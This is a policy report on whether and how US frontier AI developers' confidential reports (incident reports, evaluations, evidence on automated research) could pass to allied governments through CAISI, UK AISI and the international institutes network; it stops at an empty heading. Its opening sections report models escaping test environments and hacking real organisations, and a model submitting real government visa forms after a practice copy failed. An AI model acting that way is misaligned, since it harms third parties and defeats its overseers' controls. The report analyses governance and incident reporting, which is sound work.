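# Sharing frontier AI development reports with allied governments

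## What AI developers report and how a report can cross a border

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. They know things about their models that outsiders cannot see, such as how a model behaved in tests, what went wrong during training, and how much of the company's own work the model now does. A development report is non-public information of this kind that a developer gives to a government. It may concern the developer's models, internal use of AI, research, security or incidents. The government of the developer's own country (its home government) usually receives the report first. Whether an allied government also sees it depends on who is willing to pass it on and who can stop them.

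In Britain the natural recipient is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, NSA and CISA's federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), refers instead to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This appears to be the same centre under a new name, since the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

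An ally would want to read an American company's report mainly because the risk does not stay in America. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in the summer of 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from their testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' own researchers think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes took place. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach a hospital in Leeds as easily as one in Ohio, but British officials have far less power over a company in California than American officials do. Even in the United States, companies often disclosed the escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump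 AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

An ally that learns that a developer's research is speeding up also has more time to harden its networks before the next model arrives. It doesn't always need to see the report, because it can act on a warning to fix a particular piece of software without the developer's account of what went wrong. But it needs more than a warning to judge for itself how serious a development is.

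### Kinds of report

Some development reports could do much more harm than others if leaked. The table is ordered roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Kind of information | What it might contain | What a leak could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | What a model did, when staff noticed, how they stopped it | Evidence for lawsuits; sometimes weak points in the company's defences |
| Risk assessment of internal model use | What staff let unreleased models do, and under what checks | The existence and rough ability of unreleased models |
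| Evidence on automated AI research | How much of the company's research models carry out, and the effect on its pace | How far ahead the company is, and when its next model may come |
| Evaluation results | Performance in tests of, say, hacking or biological knowledge | Which dangerous abilities are within reach |
| Security weaknesses | Unrepaired flaws, ways around safeguards | A way in |
| Algorithmic methods | Techniques for training better models | A means of catching up without doing the research |
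| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | The model itself |

A report's place in this order can change with how detailed it is. An incident report that gives only a date and an outcome is fairly harmless, whereas a candid one sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help prevent the next incident, but Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that they could be just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. Model weights are hardly a report, but they are in the table because they mark the top of the scale and because officials who worry about leaks tend to have them in mind.

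Incident reports also reach governments differently from most other information from developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, usually required by a law, regulation or agreement. It describes information sharing as continuous, two-way and dependent on trust. A developer that briefs officials on a new capability or early internal test results is sharing information in this sense, and no event obliges it to do so.

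The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum still describes sharing with governments as a matter to explore. It also warns that companies will hold back if voluntary sharing exposes them to mandatory reporting. This incentive is real, although the Forum speaks for the companies and would be expected to favour narrow reporting duties.

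A written report differs from pre-release access, in which a government body tests a model before the public can use it. Testers with access can run their own experiments instead of relying on the developer's results, but they learn only about the model they are testing. A report can cover how the company is using a stronger model internally and what share of its research that model does, though readers have to trust the company's figures. A developer can switch off access, but it cannot recall a report once somebody has copied it. Most of the recent disputes between governments and developers have been about access, so they are only indirect evidence about what would happen to a report.

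### What the US government receives today

Much of what the US government learns about AI development comes from what companies choose to report. At the end of September 2026, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The accord endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unintended actions by models. It is nonbinding, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

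The duty to report incidents arose after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic had set the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, and the task force responded on 9 October with a reporting mandate. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) was the first to report the mandate. Every AI company must now notify the government of security incidents involving its models and remedy them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national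 security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but that its statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement.

The practical arrangements came later and are still incomplete. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, got the job of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

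The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their ten key practices for incidents during training and testing, one of which is to notify the government. The document gives the most exact definition so far of what to report. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

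All ten practices for handling an incident are voluntary, so the obligation rests on the task force's statement. It is unclear how a company's lawyers should read the two documents together. The statement had raised questions even before the practices came out, as *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 13 October.

By 12 November the administration had changed its approach. Task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report critical incidents. They thought the existing standards for taking action after a cyber incident might be discouraging companies from reporting. Eastland calls this a turnaround, since a month earlier the same task force had warned of unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. The advice went to agencies and would not obviously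 stop a private plaintiff from using a report in court. At the same meeting Michael described progress on national reporting standards, which suggests they were unfinished. Constantin adds that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that share threat intelligence with each other and the government, was due to expire in December.

The accord now has deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors should learn a great deal about the companies, but none of the dated commitments includes sharing the auditors' findings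 with the government. States also have their own rules, notably California's SB 53. Ziosi (2026) examines its implementation in *Trust but Verify*.

The federal scheme covers almost nothing about how much of a company's research its own models do. If the models do most of the research, and do it as instructed, they compromise no control, so nothing reportable has happened under the federal definition. Yet this may be the development that other governments would most like to hear about.

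Congress could change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Officials would struggle to enforce those limits without regular information on automated research. If the Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

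### Telling governments before training

Incident reports arrive after the event, but Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues for telling governments much earlier. The argument starts from voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In Commitment I, they promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before and during training as appropriate. In Commitment VII, they promised public transparency, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. If they could not publish something, they should still share it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body".

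Belfield lists eight things that a company could disclose before a large training run:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the computing power it expects to use;
- a description of the training data, for example whether it includes biological sequences;
- the expected capability of the model, and whether it will approach any risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
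- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it;
- the physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Officials can check some of these items against each other. Computing power, dataset size and the length of the run should be roughly in proportion to the capability the company predicts. If they are, officials have a reason to believe the figures, and otherwise they know what to ask about. Advance notice also lets testers plan their work and cyber agencies protect the training run from theft or sabotage. Belfield observes that before this kind of notice existed, a state might first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog post.

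Belfield takes three objections seriously: the burden on companies, the danger of revealing vulnerabilities, and the loss of commercial secrets. On the first, Belfield replies that companies already hold all this information and that writing it up costs little compared with the training run. To address the other two, Belfield proposes splitting the information. A company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government which measures it has taken. The paper does not settle the balance between openness and secrecy for several items. Publishing training dates, for example, would help schools and job centres prepare but would also help competitors predict when a release is coming.

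Belfield's argument from preparation also applies to allies, since a British cyber agency has the same use for a warning as an American one. Another of Belfield's arguments, that governments want reassurance that nobody is conducting secret or unsafe training runs on their own territory, supports informing only the home government. Commitment VII names home governments but doesn't define other trusted actors, so a company could include or leave out an ally without breaking its promise. None of the eight items on Belfield's list is the share of research that AI carries out. The list concerns single training runs, while automation of research changes how the whole company works.

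### Three routes for one report

A report can reach an ally directly from the developer, from the home government with the developer's consent, or from the home government without it. To see where each route can fail, suppose that a Californian developer called Calder finds that AI models now do most of its research. The models propose and run the experiments and interpret the results, while people choose the goals and review the conclusions. Calder's safety staff write a fifteen-page report on this and add an annex on the training method that made it possible. No model has broken a rule, so the October duty does not apply. UK AISI wants to read the report.

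On the direct route, Calder sends the report to UK AISI in London. Calder's managers and lawyers can stop this by doing nothing. If they want to send the report, the US Commerce Department may still be able to prevent them. It could treat the annex, or perhaps the whole document, as controlled technology and send Calder an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on that one company without rulemaking. The White House could also ask Calder to wait. Such a request might have no legal force, but a company that needs goodwill in Washington will hesitate to refuse. UK AISI could turn the report down, for instance if Calder demanded more secrecy than British law allowed the institute to promise.

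On the second route, Calder gives the report to CAISI, and CAISI passes it to UK AISI with Calder's agreement. Calder can stop the process at two points, by not reporting to CAISI or by later refusing consent. It can also release the fifteen pages and hold back the annex. Developers' existing agreements with the institutes may settle some of this in advance. If Calder agrees, CAISI and its superiors in the Commerce Department decide whether to pass the report on. The White House may well have a say too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. If the report reaches London, it will probably come under originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's permission. UK AISI could then read the report but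 not show it to Canada, or perhaps even to another British agency, until the supplier agreed. It would help if Calder and CAISI settled beforehand which of them counts as the supplier.

The third route also begins with CAISI holding the report, but US officials pass it on without asking Calder, or after Calder has refused. The company no longer has a veto at this step, but the government's lawyers do, because officials generally need a legal gateway, meaning a provision of law that permits disclosure, to share confidential business information. The officials' superiors can also decide that the ally's need does not justify a dispute with the company. Calder might try to block the transfer in court if it found out in time.

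In any case, Calder has a simpler remedy. It wrote this report voluntarily, and it can decline to write the next one. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) lists this among the main risks of sharing too widely. A company that no longer trusts an institute may withhold whatever the law does not compel it to hand over, and the institute may not know what to ask for. The third route is therefore much more promising for information that companies must report than for information they volunteer, such as Calder's report. The October duty might in time make incident reports mandatory.

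Both government routes can carry only information that Washington already has, and nothing in the federal scheme currently requires Calder to tell Washington that AI does most of its research. The direct route avoids this problem, but it works only if the company is willing to share the information.

### Which information is safe to pass on

Thurnherr's paper is about what UK AISI and its American counterpart should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of national institutes formed in 2024. Its simple test for officials is useful more widely. Officials start with information that would help other institutes agree on the risks, trust the sender or do better work. They then ask whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are clearly no, they should share the information by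 default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it out of the network for now, though they might still give it to a particular trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case in light of domestic priorities.

Thurnherr calls the resulting tiers "No Brainers", the "Gray Area" and "High Trust" information. The lowest tier includes standards for evaluating models and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on how to run an institute, and testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect platform. The middle tier includes unfinished safety research, forecasts of future models' abilities, and detailed evaluation methods. These methods are hard to place because criminals can use the same techniques that testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The top tier includes detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to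 models before release, and proprietary information such as model weights, algorithmic secrets and extensive knowledge of how a company develops its models.

Thurnherr puts the results of pre-release tests in the top tier until the model is released, then moves them to the middle tier. By then a rival gains less from them, and the developer has less reason to object to sharing them. But an ally that wants to prepare for a model would rather have the results before release.

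Different parts of Calder's report may belong in different tiers. The annex is an algorithmic secret and clearly belongs at the top. The fifteen pages probably do too, because they contain knowledge of the development process. But a one-sentence finding that a leading American developer has automated most of its research looks more like a capability forecast, which officials could consider for the middle tier. They may therefore be able to share the finding more widely than the evidence for it, though recipients would have to take the finding on trust.

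The test is deliberately provisional, and Thurnherr says the categories need splitting further. A more serious difficulty for Calder's case is that benefit matters only at the start, as a condition for asking the two questions. Proprietary reports therefore get the same result whether they are of modest interest or great urgency. Thurnherr suggests that sharing "High Trust" information with one trusted ally may still make sense, but the framework has no method for deciding when or on what terms.

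## Agreements between national AI institutes

Suppose that Calder, the imaginary developer, has agreed to let CAISI send its report to UK AISI. What UK AISI may do with the report depends partly on what the two institutes have agreed. Their main written arrangement is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what two parties intend to do together that usually has no legal force. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed it on 1 April 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The two governments had announced both institutes five months earlier.

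### The memorandum of April 2024

The public version of the memorandum is a short note of its key elements, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Two weeks later, Donelan listed the same five activities in a statement to MPs, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including common methods, infrastructure and processes. If both institutes test for hacking ability in roughly the same way, British staff can interpret the American institute's scores and better judge what to doubt in a developer's own test results.

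They also intend to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a cautious place to start, because no company has to give permission for such a test. In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The tests covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages, and technical experts met weekly to coordinate. NIST acknowledged that some of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between models, but the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly. The testing was part of the wider international network's work, so it is unclear whether officials also counted it towards the memorandum.

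The next two activities are joint research on AI safety and staff exchanges. On exchanges, the governments promised only to explore the idea.

The fifth matters most for development reports. The institutes intend to share information across the full range of their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". This covers almost anything an institute holds, including Calder's report, but the quoted condition limits it considerably. If American law forbids CAISI to disclose a company's confidential information, the memorandum doesn't change that. "Contracts" presumably includes the institutes' own agreements with developers. If Calder gave CAISI the report on condition that it stay there, CAISI could refuse to share it and still comply with the memorandum.

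The US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, is less guarded. It promises that the countries will share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models, and that passage has no qualification about law or contracts. But an official deciding whether to send a document to London would have to follow the memorandum, not the press release.

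The two governments said they would develop similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for testing. Britain has since formed partnerships with Canada and other countries, and it and Canada renewed theirs in October 2026.

### What the published terms leave out

The summary does not require either institute to share information. It does not list what they must tell each other, set a deadline or name an event that triggers a notice. If CAISI learned that an American developer had automated most of its research, nothing in the summary would require it to tell UK AISI. The summary uses the verb "intend" throughout, as governments usually do when they want to avoid legal obligations, though it does not explicitly state the memorandum's legal status.

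The published terms also lack rules for handling companies' confidential information. They don't specify who in the receiving institute may see a document, how staff must store it, or whether they must return or destroy it. They neither allow nor forbid onward sharing, for instance if UK AISI wanted to show a report to Britain's cyber security agency or to another ally. They have no end date and no procedure for disputes, such as when one institute thinks the other has leaked something.

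The governments may have settled some of this in the full text or in private working arrangements. Their staff discussed tests of unreleased models with each other later in 2024, and presumably had some rules for doing so. But Calder's lawyers couldn't rely on rules they had never seen. To find out who in London would read the report, they would have to ask, and then write the answer into Calder's consent.

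### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes' best-documented cooperation is a pair of pre-release tests, which concerned access to models and not written reports.

The first model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their results on 19 November. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the testing parallel, which is probably more accurate than "joint".

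In biology, US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra software tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except understanding tables in research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also assessed biology but chose not to publish its findings. It may have shared them privately with US AISI, but this isn't clear from public sources.

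The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested three areas and did not test safeguards. The version they received did not yet have all the protections planned for release. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so staff adapted their tests. A better-tuned version might have scored higher.

The hacking results show why an ally might want to run its own tests. US AISI tested o1 on 40 public challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 45% of them at least once, against 35% for the best of the older models used for comparison. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 46%, the same as the best comparison model. On easier ones it solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. So o1 looked better than the older models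 in the American tests, but no better or slightly worse in the British ones. A British official who had read only the American results would have formed a different impression of the model, although the samples are small (the American lead comes to four challenges) and the disagreement may be noise.

For both tests, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was fit for release.

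Anthropic and OpenAI each appear to have given both institutes access to their model. The institutes describe a limited period of access before each release, and in the Claude report they mention their agreements with leading AI companies. Both institutes also gave the developer their initial findings before release. They do not describe either institute giving the other a document it had received from a company. The two teams discussed how to interpret their findings, so some information about the unreleased models probably passed between the two countries, but it went to people who already had access to the model.

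The tests therefore look like two uses of the direct route, from developer to ally. They are weak evidence that CAISI could pass on a report that only CAISI had received. Calder's case is harder in this respect, because the ally has no access of its own and would be learning something new from the home government.

Information clearly moved further in one case, though it stayed within the United States. Cyber experts from CISA and the NSA reviewed records of what o1 and the comparison models had done during the American hacking tests. This was sensible, as these agencies know far more about real attacks than a young testing institute does, but it meant that an intelligence agency received material from a standards body's test. A developer that gives a report to UK AISI might reasonably expect something similar in Britain, and the published terms of the memorandum do not address this.

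The shared approach to testing also had some practical effect. US AISI modified its hacking challenges to run on UK AISI's Inspect platform, which several other national institutes now also use, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Inspect is free to download, so US AISI didn't need a memorandum to adopt it, though regular contact between the two teams may have helped.

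### New names and the technology agreement of 2025

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute and remained a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now says its work includes evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and it lists sharing findings with allies among its tasks. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the next agreement between the two countries also emphasised standards and innovation.

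The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. This second memorandum of understanding covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Most of its AI section is about data centres, exports and joint scientific research, but under one clause the institutes are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". In *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the White House said that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. The White House has published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, so the deal's terms are easier to judge than those of the 2024 memorandum.

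| Subject | April 2024, published summary | September 2025, full text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Shared methods, infrastructure and processes | Best practices in measurement and standards |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | No mention |
| Research | Joint technical work on AI safety | Better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |
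| Information sharing between the institutes | Across all activities, subject to law and contracts | No mention |
| Legal force | No explicit statement | Expressly non-binding |
| Start | Immediate | Alongside substantive progress on a trade deal |
| Ending | No published terms | Written notice, taking effect after 180 days unless the two sides agree a date |

The missing line on information sharing may not mean much, since the institutes could hardly improve their understanding of the most advanced models together without sharing information. The condition on when the agreement would take effect turned out to matter more. Under the September text, the technology agreement would become operative alongside substantive progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade deal the two governments had agreed on in May 2025.

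In mid-December, officials confirmed that the United States, unhappy with that progress, had suspended implementation of the technology agreement. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that, by Britain's account, Washington had been pressing for concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) listed the American complaints as digital regulation and food standards. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, said that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume, TRT World reported.

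None of these complaints had anything to do with AI testing. The institutes' clause was simply in the same document as everything else.

Talks restarted in February 2026. By late October the revival was still partial, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The two sides still disagreed about British online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Technology companies had also abandoned some of the investments they announced alongside the deal.

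The two governments continued to cooperate in other areas. In September 2026 they announced an AI partnership between parts of their defence ministries, which Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes as focused partly on protecting critical infrastructure. The same month they prepared to sign agreements on fusion energy and AI computing, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). It was apparently easier to make narrow deals than to revive the broad one. But the defence partnership does not operate through the AI institutes and would not obviously give UK AISI a way to receive a report from CAISI.

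The institutes' closest thing to published joint work in 2026 is multilateral guidance from the international network to which both countries belong. The network completed this guidance, its first on good practice in evaluation, in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The two institutes published two joint reports on unreleased models in 2024 but seem to have published none this year. This is only modest evidence that their cooperation has declined, since the two staffs may be talking every week without publishing anything, and they would be least likely to publicise sensitive exchanges.

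### Whether the 2024 memorandum still stands

The earlier memorandum probably still stands, at least on paper. Neither government appears to have announced a withdrawal. The British summary is still online, and its only notice is the standard one saying that it was published under an earlier government. The two governments said in the 2025 text that they did not intend to affect any existing agreements between them, so the suspension of the 2025 agreement should not have affected the memorandum. The White House's phrase "strengthens and refocuses" also makes more sense if there was still a partnership to strengthen.

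The change of names is also a weak objection. Raimondo and Donelan signed for their governments, and a government does not normally drop its commitments by renaming an office. A lawyer might question whether a non-binding memorandum counts as an "existing agreement", but that seems weak evidence that anyone meant to cancel it.

No official statement from 2026 confirms that the memorandum is in effect. It probably created no legal obligations, so "in force" describes it poorly, and it can lapse without any announcement if officials stop acting on it. It matters more to a developer or an ally whether CAISI's current leadership would still treat the clause on information sharing as a reason to contact the other institute, but the published evidence is too thin to tell.

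### What a non-binding agreement can do

A memorandum like this is quick to make. The 2024 memorandum took effect the day it was signed, without waiting for legislative approval. Such an agreement also makes joint work easier to justify, because a civil servant who wants to spend a week comparing test methods with foreign colleagues can point to a minister's signature instead of arguing each time that the work is worthwhile.

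Much of what the institutes need from each other is routine, such as comparing methods, warning each other about faulty tests and arguing over what a score means. The joint tests of 2024 suggest that this works, though the institutes might have managed some of it without a memorandum. Staff who have worked together also learn whom to trust with a draft or an awkward question, which would help with Calder's report. An analyst at UK AISI who knew how CAISI's staff assess automated research could make better use of a two-page summary from them than a stranger could of the whole report.

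But staff who trust each other still need legal authority to share information. The memorandum doesn't provide it, and the governments acknowledged this when they made information sharing subject to laws and contracts. A binding treaty wouldn't necessarily provide it either. If its drafters kept the same qualification, CAISI would be required to share only what it was already free to share, which might not include Calder's report.

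The memorandum also cannot bind a later government to its predecessor's policy. It survived a change of government in Britain, where Labour took office in July 2024 and both joint tests followed. In the United States, the Trump administration kept the partnership but changed its emphasis, then suspended the new agreement over trade. The memorandum gave Britain no legal means of contesting these political choices. Nor did it give Britain any in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the developers restored access after 17 days and that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access.

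That dispute was over models. The White House could withhold a written report held by CAISI even more easily, because it would only have to instruct its own officials, and UK AISI might never learn that the report existed.

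## The international network of AI institutes

CAISI and UK AISI also belong to a wider network of government institutes that test AI. The network has ten members, so CAISI could in principle use it to send Calder's report to the other nine at once, but members have mostly used it to compare testing methods.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024. The signatories declared a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include", among other things, "the sharing of information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate".

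That wording is broad enough to cover Calder's report, but it leaves each member almost completely free. Sharing is one example of a step members may take, and only when appropriate. The statement gives no test of what is appropriate and names nobody to decide, so presumably each government decides for itself. CAISI could withhold the report because Calder objected, a lawyer was nervous or the White House preferred not to share it, and it would not have to tell the other members that the report existed. The memorandum between the United States and Britain, signed seven weeks earlier, is a little firmer because its condition refers to laws and contracts, which a lawyer can check.

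The signatories also mentioned monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, this time without the qualifier "as appropriate", but a government can monitor incidents without telling anyone else. They based their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity may be difficult because few members have a frontier developer and most could offer CAISI nothing comparable in return.

Signing the statement did not guarantee membership. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, reports that Germany and Italy signed and were potential members, but that the United States confirmed Kenya as the final member instead in September 2024. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

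The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, and the United States became the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The agenda covered AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (models that can serve many uses) and risk assessment. The funding went to research into AI-generated content, for which Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reported more than $11 million.

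The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement, and TIME quoted the members describing the network as a forum. A forum suits scientists who want to compare methods. Passing on a company's secrets is a different task, and the officials who can approve it often work in other parts of government.

### What the members have tested together

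The network's first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, involved only three institutes. Far more members joined an exercise on how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, helped with the Australian contribution. The exercise aimed to develop a better shared method for testing models across many languages.

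This was a good subject for a network. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and an institute whose staff speak that language is much more likely to notice. No single institute could easily cover so many languages.

The Australian account lists nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, which had chaired the launch a few months before. The account first appeared in February 2025, three weeks after a new American administration took office, so the absence may reflect only the transition. Still, it shows that the network can do useful work without the home government of most frontier developers, as long as that work doesn't depend on American information.

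Both exercises concerned models and not written reports. Neither offers any sign that one institute gave another a developer's confidential document.

### A new name and the guidance of 2026

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs earlier that year. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role as helping to shape work on scientific measurement. In September 2026 Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the government in the House of Lords, put it more strongly, saying that the UK "chairs" the network (UK Parliament, *Artificial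 Intelligence*, 2026). Neither role seems to give Britain the power to make other members share anything.

The United States is still a member, as Lord Wood's answer confirmed, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST, CAISI's parent body, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

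According to NIST, the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The United States therefore has a reason to stay in the network, since it can spread American testing methods without disclosing anything about American companies.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* introduces the areas of agreement and unsettled questions that the members published in February 2026. Their first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. In an automated evaluation, software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and covers the work from deciding what to measure to finding faults in the test.

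Some of its advice would help an official who had to read a developer's own results. Evaluators comparing two models should always mark the answers in the same way, but they may need to give the models different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. They should also check the automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample, and record every change they make to the test. An analyst in London could ask whether Calder had done these things before trusting its scores.

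The guidance is less useful for the main question in Calder's report. Calder claims that models now propose and run most of its experiments, and an institute would learn little about that from a multiple-choice test. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves out tests of a model's safeguards and behavioral tendencies, as well as studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Tests of AI agents are also formally out of scope, although NAAIMES notes that many of the same practices apply to them. According to the AI Security Institute, the members intend to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

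Individual members published their own papers alongside the guidance. The French institute wrote about what evaluators should do when they are short of time, computing power, expertise or access to models. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible while practising "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that could help someone cause harm, such as data from tests on biological weapons or hacking, or what they had learned about jailbreaks.

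This seems a sensible rule for publication. But the details evaluators keep from the public are often those another government's institute would most like to see, and the members have not published a procedure for sharing them privately.

### Proposals for the network's work

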